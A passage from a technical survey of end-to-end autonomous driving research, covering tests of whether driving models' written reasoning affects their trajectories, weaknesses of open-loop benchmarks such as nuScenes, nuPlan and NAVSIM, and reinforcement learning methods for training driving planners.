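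The written reasoning used in training is an interpretation of the driver's behavior, because recordings don't include the driver's own reasons. The training set in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), for example, consists of about 100,000 recorded scenes to which the researchers added written reasoning. A network can learn to write a convincing interpretation without using it to decide how to drive.

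### Whether the reasoning steers the car

Changing a model's reasoning and watching its trajectory directly tests whether the reasoning affects the driving. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues kept the images the same, replaced the model's own reasoning with an altered version, and measured how far the trajectory moved on average over its waypoints. Any new wording can disturb a network a little, so they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

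These are the results in meters on 349 recorded driving events:

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning deleted | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Reasoning replaced by meaningless filler | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Decision rewritten to a different one | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
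| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was reasoning text than on its content. Deleting the text moved the path a quarter as much as blanking the cameras did, but most edits that changed the text's meaning had far smaller effects. The same held for AutoVLA on a second dataset and for ORION, another driving model, whose path hardly changed even when the researchers replaced the decision in the text with a different one.

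Alpamayo-1.5 responded to meaning much more consistently, but its largest response was still only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the sentence moved the path no more than rewording it did, so the model evidently could plan without it. Although a wrong sentence influenced the trajectory, the correct one seems to have added little to the information from the images.

A weak response to an edited sentence can be safe driving. For example, a planner should ignore a sentence that has been changed to call for steering toward a stopped truck. Blanking the cameras is also an extreme comparison. The experiment measures how much the path depends on the words, which determines whether an engineer or a crash investigator can rely on them as an explanation.

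Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning and trajectory agreed in the unedited outputs. When AutoVLA's reasoning called for a move to the left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5 matched in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. The test may understate agreement for the Alpamayo models because it judges a path by the side on which it ends, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right would count as a contradiction.

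AutoVLA's words and its path agreed about nine times in ten, but changing the meaning of the words usually had little effect on the path. Both may follow from something else, such as the driving instruction the model receives. The words would then be like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example, which matched the driver's action without causing it.

In another experiment, the researchers erased the object named in the reasoning, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran each model again. None of the new reasoning mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the reasoning depends on the images. But the new trajectory did not always match the new decision. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated maneuver from a nudge right to a nudge left, but its trajectory stayed about the same.

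Manalu and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Song and others trained driving models with and without written reasoning. The models still planned well without the reasoning, and even without camera images, but they planned worse without background information supplied as text. Song's group proposed that the reasoning is a byproduct of planning and not a step in it. Alpamayo-1.5's response to altered sentences shows that this is not true of every model, at least when the sentence is wrong.

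Developers have begun trying to detect mismatches between a model's reasoning and its trajectory, or to reduce them through training. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares the two while the car drives. The comparison is difficult because the reasoning refers to things in the scene, such as a pedestrian the car should yield to, while the trajectory is only a list of positions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* instead trains the model with rewards for accurate trajectories, correct format and faithful reasoning, the last judged by a trained critic. A model could earn a reward for agreement by describing its path well, even if the path would be the same without the description. The study also compares its method with one that swaps in other reasoning and rewards the model according to the result. That method comes closer to training the path to depend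 on the reasoning.

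## Scores on recorded drives and what they fail to show, from 2018

UniAD, VAD and later systems became known for their scores on recorded drives. These scores help in choosing between networks only if the networks that match the human driver more closely also drive better. Researchers had tested that assumption in a simulator in 2018 and found only weak support for it.

### Steering error and driving success

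In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data (0.2 to 80 hours). The researchers saved each network at up to 11 points during training and measured every saved version's steering error on recorded drives. They then had each version drive 25 routes with traffic and counted how many it completed.

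They compared the two results with a correlation coefficient. Ignoring its sign, the coefficient is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship and 1 when either one determines the other. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. These are the coefficients for an unfamiliar town and weather, counting only the half of the versions with the better recorded scores:

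| Measure on recorded drives | Correlation with routes completed |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, front camera | 0.39 |
| The same, with steering disturbances in the recordings | 0.54 |
| The same, with two side cameras added | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right, front camera | 0.65 |
| Error above a set fraction of the correct angle, front camera | 0.64 |

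Squared error, the standard measure, accounted for only about 15% of the variation in driving success. Adding side-camera images to the test data made the scores better predictors because these images show the road as it looks from a car heading off course, so the test covers recovery as well as ordinary driving. Engineers had been adding such views to training data since ALVINN.

The last measure in the table counts the frames in which the error exceeds a given fraction of the correct steering value. With a fraction of 10%, a network may miss a steering value of 0.5 by 0.05, but a value of 0.02 by only 0.002. Even good networks failed this test on about 90% of frames, so the number means little by itself, but it was useful for ranking networks. It ranked the best driver first in 10 of 12 comparisons, while squared error did so in 6.

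Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar steering errors. One completed most of its routes, while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large error that lasts a moment hardly changes an average over thousands of frames, but it can cause a crash. All the driving took place in one simulator, so the exact coefficients may not hold elsewhere.

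### nuScenes and a network without cameras

Researchers working on joint networks nevertheless settled on an open-loop test. It used nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore made for perception research. The network plans three seconds ahead, and researchers measure its displacement error and collision rate, as Hu and colleagues did for UniAD. nuScenes came with no standard planning score, so research groups wrote their own, and results from different papers were often not comparable.

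Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, asked how much of this test requires seeing the road. Their network, AD-MLP, used no cameras or lidar. Its 21 input numbers gave the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Two hidden layers turned these into a path. The network had about 283,000 parameters, close to PilotNet's 250,000 in 2016.

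AD-MLP's average displacement error was 0.29 meters, compared with 0.37 for VAD, which used six cameras. Its collision rate was higher, 0.19% compared with 0.14%, but that difference amounts to two or three plans out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP "an impractical toy". It can't detect pedestrians, so it isn't fit to drive a car.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with the same scoring code for every system. They removed past positions from the small network's input because a human driver had produced them, leaving only the ego status and the command. They also measured how often plans crossed the edge of the road.

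| Planner | Displacement error | Collisions with road users | Crossings of the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego status and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

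Without ego status (data on the car's own motion, such as its speed), UniAD and VAD had larger displacement errors than a rule that always drives straight. Adding ego status reduced their errors to roughly those of a network that had no camera input.

Li and colleagues changed VAD's inputs one at a time. When they replaced all the camera images with blank ones, VAD no longer detected anything, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. When they kept the images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 meters. This is the pattern of causal confusion, with VAD using the speed reading as a shortcut.

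In 73.9% of nuScenes, the car drives straight ahead, and continuing at the current speed is nearly correct. Suppose a network without camera input has an average error of 0.2 meters on this part of the data and 1 meter on the rest, or 0.41 meters overall. A network with camera input that has errors of 0.4 and 0.5 meters averages 0.43 meters. It scores worse overall, although its error is half as large where driving is difficult.

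When Li and colleagues added a lane-mapping task to a simple planner, its average displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 meters and its overall collision rate also rose. In turns, however, the collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Only 13% of the test scenes were turns, so the overall averages did not show the improvement.

The command also contained information about the path the model had to predict. In Zhai and colleagues' test, as in earlier work, the command was "left" whenever the recorded car ended up more than 2 meters to the left within three seconds. The collision check divided the ground into half-meter cells, and on that grid about 2% of the human drivers' own paths counted as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

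UniAD's final step uses a hand-written calculation to move the plan away from other road users. This step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the new measure, the share of plans that crossed the road's edge, rose from 1.72% to 7.83%. Neither the calculation nor the usual scores included a term for the road's edge.

### nuPlan and the return of a simple rule

nuPlan, which the company Motional released in 2021, made it possible to test planners on real traffic in closed loop. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe how it works. The simulator starts from a recorded scene, and the planner's output then moves the car. The planner receives a detailed map and accurate positions for other road users instead of camera images, so the test covers planning only. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or follow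 a simple program that reacts to the car. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay theirs.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used nuPlan to compare learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead. The car keeps to the middle of its lane and accelerates by

$$a\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^{*}/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

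where *v* is its speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead, *s*\* a safety margin, *a* the greatest acceleration, and δ a constant. Take *a* = 1 m/s², *v*₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4 and *s*\* = 10 meters. A car moving at 7.5 m/s with a 20-meter gap accelerates at 0.69 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 10 meters, it begins to slow down.

All scores in this table run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches the human's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores combine measures of collisions, staying on the road, progress, obeying speed limits and comfort over 15-second drives.

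| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned, no view of other road users) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
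| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The old formula drove better than every learned planner but had the worst open-loop score. It may choose a different lane from the human, which lowers its open-loop score but does no harm on the road. PDM-Open usually chose the human's lane, but its small errors accumulated until it drove off the road.

Two smaller experiments also showed that a change can raise a planner's open-loop score while lowering its closed-loop score. When Dauner and colleagues added the car's past motion to a learned planner that otherwise received only the car's current state, the open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but the closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38. When they cut the formula's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54.

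PDM-Closed extends the formula. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three lane positions, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the best using a written scoring rule. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

PDM-Hybrid adds a learned network that adjusts only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the network doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which ranked entries by the average of nuPlan's three scores. When the researchers let the network adjust the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the score with reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58.

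This is strong evidence against the open-loop score but weaker evidence that rule-based planners drive better than learned ones. PDM-Closed received perfect information about its surroundings, and its scoring rule closely resembled nuPlan's. It also never changed lanes.

The simulated traffic was unrealistic too. Replayed cars don't respond to the simulated car and may drive into it, while the reacting cars stay in the middle of their lanes and drive too passively. Even the human's recorded drive scored only 80 with reacting traffic, probably in part because the surrounding cars no longer moved as they had in the recording. A planner can therefore score higher than a human on this test without being a better driver.

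### NAVSIM's four seconds

nuPlan's simulator couldn't produce camera images, so it couldn't test networks such as UniAD. *NAVSIM* (2024), by a group that included Dauner, avoids the problem by never needing a second image. The network receives real sensor data from one moment and plans four seconds ahead. A simulated car then follows that plan to the end while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

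$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

Each part lies between 0 and 1. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object, and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if at any point the car would soon hit something by keeping its speed and direction, and C measures comfort. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92. The same plan scores 0.5 if it comes too close to another car and 0 if it leaves the road. A plan loses no points for differing from the human's if it is equally safe.

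The group also removed the easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, holding speed and direction scored 79 out of 100 and the human drivers scored 91. The group dropped scenes in which holding course scored above 80, as well as scenes in which the human scored below 80, which often had labeling errors. Holding course then scored 22 and the humans 95. The human score is partly a result of removing the humans' worst scenes.

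The new test changed the ranking of some well-known systems. TransFuser, which came from the CARLA research and needs far less computation to train, matched UniAD on it.

*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 91.2, shared by its own system and DiffusionDriveV2 and about four points below the human drivers. TransFuser scored 84.0 and UniAD 83.4. But a planner can get much of this score without responding to traffic. Wei and colleagues trained a version of their system to follow the route as if no other road users existed, and it still scored 78.7. Its collision sub-score was 94.6 out of 100, presumably because a car that keeps to its lane at a reasonable speed seldom hits anything in four seconds.

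The final system generates many candidate plans, and a network trained to predict NAVSIM's sub-scores picks one. This step raised the result from 89.9 to 91.2. A system that learns the scoring formula can improve its score without driving better in situations the formula doesn't cover.

According to *BLUE* (2026), NAVSIM does not model long interactions or errors that build up over time. If one car cuts in front of another, the second does not react, and the drives are too short to show a network drifting out of its lane after ten seconds.

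### Pseudo-simulation and its extended score

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced NAVSIM's second version, addresses part of this problem. Before testing, software reconstructs the recorded scene in three dimensions and renders images from positions near those the car might reach. The network must also plan from these images, and its score gives the most weight to those closest to where its first plan would have taken the car. This tests recovery from an error without a full simulation.

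The score became stricter too. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) lists nine sub-scores for the extended version, EPDMS, including new ones for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Wei and colleagues report 89.5 for their system on the standard test scenes and 87.5 for DiffusionDriveV2. These numbers depend on a correction to the scoring code, which now considers whether the human driver committed the same fault. Under the original code, the two systems scored 86.0 and 85.5, so the correction raised each score by more than the original gap between them. A network given only ego status scored 64.0 under the original code. Blind planners matched the best systems on nuScenes, whereas here they score about three-quarters as high.

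### Closed-loop tests with images

Bench2Drive (2024) tests complete systems in closed loop in CARLA. According to Xu and colleagues, it comes with a shared training set of 13,628 clips, so that differences in training data don't decide the comparison. The tests use short routes, each built around one situation, to show which situations a system can handle. This is harder to see on long routes because CARLA's driving score multiplies the penalties. Six collisions with vehicles leave a score of 0.6⁶, or about 5%, however well the system drove otherwise.

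As with the earlier CARLA tests, a high score shows mainly that a network can drive among CARLA's programmed traffic.

HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, reconstructs real streets from recorded images and renders a new view at every step, and its other vehicles react to the car. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* uses HUGSIM to test planners trained only on NAVSIM's data, in scenes at four difficulty levels. HUGSIM's images look much more like real streets than CARLA's do, but they may contain flaws like those PilotNet learned to steer by.

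## Reinforcement learning added to imitation, from 2021

Imitation learning doesn't measure how serious an error is. A plan that runs 30 centimeters too far to the right adds the same amount to the loss on an empty road as beside a cyclist. The network also isn't trained on the results of its own actions, because every training image comes from a human's drive.

Reinforcement learning can supply both. The policy drives in a simulator, and training raises its expected total reward

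$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the policy's action, *R* is the reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.92, a collision ten steps away counts 43% as much as an immediate one, so training also changes the earlier actions that led to it. But someone has to write *R*, and the rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed show how easily that goes wrong.

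### A coach trained by reward

Networks such as TransFuser copied experts that followed hand-written rules, which limited how well the networks could drive. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), Zhang, Liniger and colleagues replaced the rules with a network called Roach, which learned to drive in the CARLA simulator by trial and error, without demonstrations. Roach received an overhead drawing, made from the simulator's data, of the road, route, traffic lights and other road users. It trained for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of simulated driving, which took roughly a week on one machine.

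At each step, the main part of the reward was

$$1-\frac{|v-v^{*}|}{6}-0.5\,d-\varphi$$

*v* is the car's speed in meters per second, *v*\* the desired speed, *d* the distance in meters from the center of the route, and φ the heading error in radians. A car driving at the desired 6 m/s, 0.2 meters off center, with a heading error of 0.05 radians (about 3°), earns a reward of 0.85. If a vehicle ahead lowers the desired speed to 3 m/s and the car doesn't slow down, the reward falls to 0.35. Abrupt steering reduced the reward by 0.1, and a collision or running a red light ended the drive with a larger penalty.

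A policy trained with a standard version of the algorithm learned to stand still, a failure that a heavy crash penalty can also cause. The researchers solved this with more hand-written guidance, an extra loss applied to the policy's last ten seconds of actions. It shifted those actions toward braking when a drive ended in a collision or a red-light violation, and toward accelerating when the car had gotten stuck.

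The desired speed in Roach's reward came from the obstacle detector in CARLA's rule-based autopilot, so Roach learned the detector's faults. On highways, Roach slowed for vehicles in neighboring lanes because the detector counted them as obstacles. It tended to collide after right turns because the detector covered only a narrow sector ahead. Zhang and colleagues recommend a better detector or a reward that doesn't need one.

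They then used Roach to teach a camera network, a version of CILRS, with DAgger. The table gives results in busy traffic, in a town and weather not used in training.

| Driver | Routes completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network, copying the autopilot's actions | 31% | 43 |
| Camera network, copying Roach's actions | 57% | 66 |
| Camera network, copying Roach's action probabilities | 74% | 79 |
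| Camera network, also copying Roach's internal features | 87% | 88 |
| CARLA autopilot | 91% | 79 |
| Roach | 95% | 96 |

Roach was a reinforcement learning agent that served as the expert for camera networks to imitate. Besides its chosen action, it could supply the probabilities of all possible actions and the features it used to calculate them. The last camera network also received the turn command in a different way, so the features may not account for all of its improvement. The CARLA autopilot's low driving score came largely from red lights, as it often waited so long at a junction that it missed the green.

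The first row understates how well imitation of the autopilot worked. In the test weather, CARLA wrongly drew some puddle reflections as black patches, and the network that imitated the autopilot got stuck about 19 times per kilometer. The networks that imitated Roach received the same faulty images but got stuck much less often.

### Imitation with a safety reward

Roach learned nothing from people, so its reward had to describe every aspect of driving that mattered. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Waymo, Google and UC Berkeley let human demonstrations define most of good driving and used a reward only for safety. Their policy maximizes

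$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The first part is the expected reward from driving in simulation. The second part, weighted by λ, is larger when the policy gives a high probability to the human drivers' actions in the dataset *D*. Both parts guide the policy in familiar situations, but only the reward guides it in situations that are absent from the data.

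The reward is the sum of two terms:

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d_{\text{vehicle}}-1,\ 0)$$

$$R_{\text{off-road}}=\mathrm{clip}(d_{\text{edge}}-1,\ -2,\ 0)$$

Here *d*<sub>vehicle</sub> is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle, and *d*<sub>edge</sub> is the distance to the road's edge, which is negative once the car has left the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 meters from a parked van and 0.7 meters from the edge receives a reward of −0.6 − 0.3, or −0.9. A car more than a meter from both the nearest vehicle and the edge receives 0. These graded penalties worked better than a flat −1 for each collision or road departure, probably because they also penalize near misses according to how close they were.

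The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of Waymo driving in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second segments. The policy received the output of Waymo's perception system instead of camera images. The simulation used log replay, and the short segments limited how far the simulated car could drift from the recorded drive.

To find hard situations, the researchers trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labeled segments. It predicted whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss in a segment. All the methods drove best when trained on the hardest tenth of the data, and the table compares them after that training. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and the last column gives the distance covered as a share of the human driver's.

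| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | General test set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

In MGAIL, the closed-loop imitation method, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from human driving, while the policy learns to drive so that the network cannot tell the difference. MGAIL had fewer failures than behavior cloning, even though it had no reward for safety.

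On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than cloning. On the general test set, MGAIL failed less often, but the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The general set came from a different batch of recordings, which may be why its failure rates are higher than those for the hardest half of the other batch. The reward therefore helped mainly in rare, dangerous situations, while closed-loop imitation was at least as good in ordinary traffic.

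The combined policy also traveled less distance than the humans, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large increase in failures, but a larger reward made the driving less safe. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerves and abrupt acceleration. In one case, the car slowed down in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind.

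Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of MGAIL and 40 of the combined policy. MGAIL clipped the side of another object in 16 cases and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined policy. But the combined policy moved into a wrong lane or merged badly in 7 cases, while MGAIL did so in none. The reward had no term for lanes, traffic lights or comfort, so the policy had to learn these from the demonstrations, and optimizing the reward could make it depart from the demonstrated behavior.

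In another 15 of the combined policy's failures, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Replayed drivers never brake for the car, so log replay overstates the danger of driving differently from the human and can train a policy to avoid doing so.

### Closed-loop training without a reward

A policy can also learn from its own driving without a hand-written reward if something supplies the correct action wherever it ends up. Roach supplied those actions in CARLA, but a recording of real traffic has no expert to ask. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) used the recording itself to supply them, and fine-tuned models that simulate the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Zhejun Zhang had also led the work on Roach.

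The difficulty is that the recorded path is a sensible target only while the simulated car is doing roughly the same thing. If the human turned left and the model goes straight on, a correction toward the human's path would steer the car across the junction. The method, called CAT-K, prevents this at every half-second step:

1. The model assigns a probability to each of 2,048 short movements.
2. Software takes the 32 most likely and carries out the one that ends closest to the recorded next position.
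3. The training target is whichever of all 2,048 movements would bring the road user closest to that recorded position from where it is now.

If only the single most likely movement were available in the second step, the model would drive entirely by its own choices. With all 2,048 movements available, it would nearly replay the recording, as in behavioral cloning. With 32 available, it makes errors typical of its own driving but stays close enough to the recording that the recording can be used to correct them.

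The results depended heavily on how much freedom the model had during further training. On a realism score from 0 to 1, a cloned model scored 0.758. Further training in which it always followed its most likely movements lowered the score to 0.636, while CAT-K raised it to 0.762. On Waymo's public leaderboard, a model with 7 million parameters trained with CAT-K scored 0.770, ahead of a model with 102 million parameters at 0.761. Careful tuning of ordinary cloning had already brought the small model to 0.767, so CAT-K itself accounts for about 0.003 of the 0.009 lead.

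The benefit was clearer for a planner that controlled only the ego vehicle. Collisions fell from 5.7% of scenes to 4.2%, and departures from the road fell from 0.53% to 0.35%. The test had only 880 scenes, so the drop in road departures amounts to about two scenes. Training the planner with its own most likely choices cut collisions almost as much, but more than doubled departures from the road.

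comma.ai's simulator supplies the correct action in another way. Goff and colleagues trained a world model, a network that predicts future camera images from past images and the car's movements. It also receives a one-second clip from later in the same recording, starting up to nine seconds into it. The generated video has to lead to that clip. A second output of the same network is a path that leads there from the car's current position, and the driving policy learns to copy it.

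If the policy has let the simulated car drift to the left, this later clip still shows the car in its lane a few seconds later, so the network's path returns to the lane. Without the clip, the network's paths did not recover from bad positions. Pomerleau and NVIDIA had calculated such recoveries with a formula, while comma.ai's network learned them from 400,000 minutes of recorded driving. The policy never receives the clip, so it must learn to recover from the camera images alone.

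The clip also influences the rest of the scene. In one example, a traffic light turns green because it is green in the clip. When the researchers pushed the simulated car half a meter sideways, the generated images showed a smaller shift. Training on these images presumably makes a policy's errors appear slightly smaller than they are.

The policy trained in the world model passed 43 of 44 tests of lane keeping and lane changing, one fewer than the policy trained in comma.ai's older simulator, which alters recorded images. The world model can simulate more situations than the older simulator, whose images break down beyond about four meters from the recorded path and whose other cars can't react to the policy's driving.

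comma.ai released both policies to customers in openpilot. Over about two months, a group of 500 users made 47,047 trips with the policy trained in the older simulator and 40,026 with the one trained in the world model. The system was switched on for 48% of the distance with the older simulator's policy and 52% with the world model's. The policies only steered, and a conventional cruise control set the speed. These figures show that the training method can produce a usable product, but users choose when to switch the system on, and Goff and colleagues give no rates of takeovers or crashes.

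### RAD and reconstructed streets

Lu and colleagues' policy drove from a list of lanes and vehicles, so their simulator didn't have to produce images. Training a camera network by trial and error requires new realistic images after every action. In *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the chip company Horizon Robotics produced such images from recorded drives using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many soft colored blobs that software can quickly draw from a new viewpoint.

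The network first learns to detect lanes and road users, then to imitate expert drivers. In the last stage, it drives through reconstructions of risky clips in dense traffic. Four events bring a penalty:

- a collision with a moving road user
- a collision with a stationary object
- a position too far from the human driver's path
- a heading too different from the human driver's

Any of these also ends the drive, partly because the reconstructed images become unreliable afterward. Training alternates between these simulated drives and imitation of recorded ones, which keeps the policy's driving from becoming jerky and unnatural.

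Gao and colleagues report a collision rate one-third that of imitation-based systems, measured in reconstructed streets not used in training. The other vehicles in training replayed recorded movements, so the policy could not learn how drivers respond to it.

RAD's reward also limits what the policy can learn. Two of its four terms penalize straying from the human's path, so the policy can't learn a good maneuver that differs greatly from what the human did. The term that penalizes hitting moving road users changes only the policy's choice of speed, and the other three terms change only its steering. RAD therefore learns from the collision penalty to brake for a moving car, but not to steer around it.

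Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* that a human driver's small deviations from the middle of the lane reflect driving style or imprecise control, and that a network trained to copy them learns false connections. Their network moves each recorded position onto the nearest lane centerline it has detected, unless the centerline is too far away. The human's path still determines which lane to aim for. A penalty also applies when the plan overlaps the predicted positions of other road users.

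Without reinforcement learning, this network reached a driving score of 78 on Bench2Drive and completed 49% of the tasks, far more than the same network trained by imitation alone. NVIDIA had taken a similar step when it trained PilotNet to aim for the middle of the lane. Aiming for the middle suits most driving, but a human driver's slight move to give a cyclist room would count as noise.

### Tuning plans to a score

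Many recent systems use a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computation because it requires no simulated drive. A generator such as a diffusion planner produces a group of candidate trajectories for one recorded scene, and a formula scores each of them, often with the same measures NAVSIM uses for testing. Training then makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If four plans score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the average is 0.525, so the first two become more likely and the last two less likely. The formula can score plans the human driver didn't follow, so training isn't limited to the recorded trajectory.

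DiffusionDriveV2 starts its generator from typical trajectories and applies the method both within and between them. *FeaXDrive* (2026) adds a term for whether a car could physically follow the path. In *ReflectDrive-2* (2026), the network drafts a trajectory and then edits it, and only the edited version receives a reward, so the network learns to produce drafts that it can improve. *CLEAR* (2026) trains in closed loop but keeps a pretrained vision-language model's plan as the starting point. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the plan's target speed and its sideways position at fixed distances ahead.

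Combining several measures into one number hides why a plan scored well. A cautious plan and a fast one that passes close to a pedestrian may get the same total. *HAD* (2026) therefore keeps the measures separate during training.

A planner can also score higher without retraining. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) start from a planner's own proposals and search for trajectories that a learned scoring network rates more highly. This improved all seven planners they tried, including in closed loop on HUGSIM. The best reached 94.7 on NAVSIM's first version, about the same as the human drivers' score.

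### When a higher score means worse driving

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Toyota's North American research division, found in *Beyond the Benchmark* that training a planner to raise a score can make a car more dangerous. They adapted a publicly released diffusion planner to a new vehicle, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on a trajectory score. The planner's score on recorded drives rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed loop its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

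The reward scored each plan as a whole, but a car follows only the beginning of a plan before the network makes a new one. Suppose every plan has the car speed up by 0.3 m/s at the start and slow down later. Each plan may score well, but the car never reaches the part where it slows down. After ten plans, it is going 3 m/s too fast.

The direct remedy is to let the planner drive in a generative world model, which produces new camera images after every step. Xu and colleagues distinguish between using such models to create training data and using them to improve a policy directly. Generating video is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to do less of it. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes two systems. Drive-WM generates videos of several possible futures and chooses a safer trajectory, while DriveWorld-VLA predicts the future as internal features instead of images.

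Zhu and colleagues found that they didn't need new images at all. In their method, the planner receives the recorded images, while software updates the car's speed and position according to the planner's own choices. Over a few seconds, the car stays close enough to the recorded drive for the images to remain roughly correct. The reward for a plan is

$$R = R_{\text{exec}}\,\bigl(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{hum}}\bigr)$$

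where *R*<sub>exec</sub> scores the drive that results from repeated planning. *R*<sub>hum</sub> is 1 if the change of speed at the start of the plan is within 1 m/s of the range human drivers show in similar conditions, and it falls to 0 over the next 1 m/s. It is also 0 if the start of the plan is unsafe. The constant α sets how much the human range matters. If *R*<sub>exec</sub> is 0.9, α is 0.5 and the plan speeds up by 0.4 m/s more than the tolerated amount, *R*<sub>hum</sub> is 0.6 and the reward is 0.72.

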